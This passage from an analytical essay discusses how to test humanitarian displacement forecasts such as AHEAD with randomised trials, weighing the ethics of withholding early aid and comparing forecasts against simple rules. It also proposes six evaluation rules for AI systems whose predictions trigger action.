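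Even these estimates are optimistic, because one offensive can affect many provinces at once. Researchers would probably have to randomise groups of neighbouring districts to limit the effects of people moving between them. Dialogue is even harder to test, because it involves all sides of a conflict and few countries have enough separate conflicts to randomise.

### Is it right to withhold early aid?

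The objection to these trials is serious. If a forecast suggests that families will soon have to flee, leaving some of them without help for research treats them as a means to an end. The families may not be free to refuse, and aid agencies are supposed to help according to need, not by lottery. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can be "ethically fraught", depending on what is being tested.

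One reply is that agencies rarely have enough money for everyone. If a budget covers 20 of 40 equally threatened districts, 20 will go without whether a manager or a lottery chooses. Liu and colleagues cite an early example from a programme for unemployed people. It gave priority to those likely to stay out of work longest, and chose by lottery among people at the cut-off when there weren't enough places.

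Another reply is that nobody yet knows whether acting on displacement forecasts helps. Kjærum and Madsen themselves call for more evidence on the effects of early action. A warning could make people flee needlessly or provoke an attack. Without a comparison group, an agency could repeat a harmful programme for years. A trial can also leave existing aid in place and test only an addition to it.

These replies justify only some trials. A lottery seems defensible for costly supplies when districts face similar risks and the agency can stop the trial early if one group does much worse. If one district is clearly in more danger, it should get help first. An agency also shouldn't create a shortage to make a lottery possible. A six-week delay could be deadly where fighting is about to begin, and a lottery would not be defensible for warnings of an imminent attack.

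Researchers should not create random variation by giving staff false forecasts, because randomising which districts get extra help provides much the same evidence without deceiving anyone.

### Is the forecast better than a simple rule?

A trial may find that early aid works without showing that anyone needed AHEAD to decide where to send it. To test whether AHEAD was needed, an agency has to compare decisions based on AHEAD with decisions based on a simpler rule.

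Let c be the cost of acting in one district, and v the average benefit of acting in a district where displacement would otherwise rise by more than 1,200. Assume that acting elsewhere brings no benefit. Using the figures for 100 cases in which nobody acts, the net benefits would be:

- following AHEAD: 40v − 54c;
- acting everywhere: 57v − 100c;
- never acting: 0.

AHEAD is the best of the three only if c is between about 37% and 74% of v. If acting costs more than that, the agency should never act, and if it costs less, the agency should act everywhere. The cheapest preparations may therefore not need a forecast.

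The calculation gives the wrong answer if the agency uses records that its own aid has changed. With 30 hits instead of 40, the upper limit falls from 74% to 56%. The agency would then abandon some worthwhile aid because earlier aid had succeeded.

Few agencies can act everywhere, so it would be fairer to compare the forecast with a rule that selects the same number of districts, such as those with the most fighting last month. This comparison matters because a simple rule may work just as well. In the Wisconsin study, Perdomo and colleagues found that information about schools and districts alone would have identified pupils for extra help as effectively as the individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Displacement may be similarly concentrated, since people often flee the same places again.

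A trial comparing AHEAD with a simple rule could cover only the districts that one selects and the other doesn't. If each selects 54 districts and 44 are on both lists, those 44 get aid regardless. A lottery then decides whether the other 10 places go to AHEAD's choices or the rule's, and researchers compare total displacement across all 20 disputed districts. This design denies aid to fewer people for the sake of the research, but it also produces fewer useful cases. If the lists rarely differ, the agency might as well use the cheaper rule.

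### Rules for AI systems that guide action on what they predict

The same problems affect many AI systems outside aid. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can give them extra care and prevent it. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance. For any system of this kind, the evidence above supports six rules:

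1. **State the assumed policy.** The developer should specify which actions a prediction takes for granted.
2. **Log predictions and responses.** The organisation should save each prediction before the outcome, along with who saw it and what they did.
3. **Test accuracy without a response.** Accuracy scores should come from cases in which nobody acted on the prediction, or from a design that corrects for the action.
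4. **Protect the training data.** Developers should mark outcomes that the system may have changed and not retrain on them as if they were unaffected.
5. **Measure the effect on people.** Researchers should compare outcomes such as health or safety with those of a similar group. A fall in accuracy is not enough reason to withdraw a system, and steady accuracy is not enough reason to keep it.
6. **Compare decisions with a simple rule.** A complex system should lead to better decisions than a cheap alternative would.

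The table shows how far the published evidence on four displacement systems meets these rules.

| Rule | AHEAD | Foresight | CLIFDEW-GRID | EU yearly projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed policy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated |
| Log | Trigger and actions agreed in advance; no full log published | Forecasts published; responses not | None published | Decisions published; detailed forecast secret |
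| Accuracy without a response | Hindcasts | Mostly hindcasts | Hindcasts | No test published |
| Training data | No safeguard reported | No safeguard reported | No safeguard reported | Unknown |
| Effect on people | No comparison group | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simple rule | Compared for accuracy only | Compared for accuracy only | Compared for accuracy only | No comparison published |

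The hindcasts meet the third rule only in part, because past aid and border policies still affected the outcomes. AHEAD comes closest to meeting the rules overall, since its plans link a forecast level to specific actions. It is also the easiest to test, because the Council is still setting it up in several countries. If the Council can't start everywhere at once, it could choose by lottery which districts join first, but this won't be possible once every district has joined.
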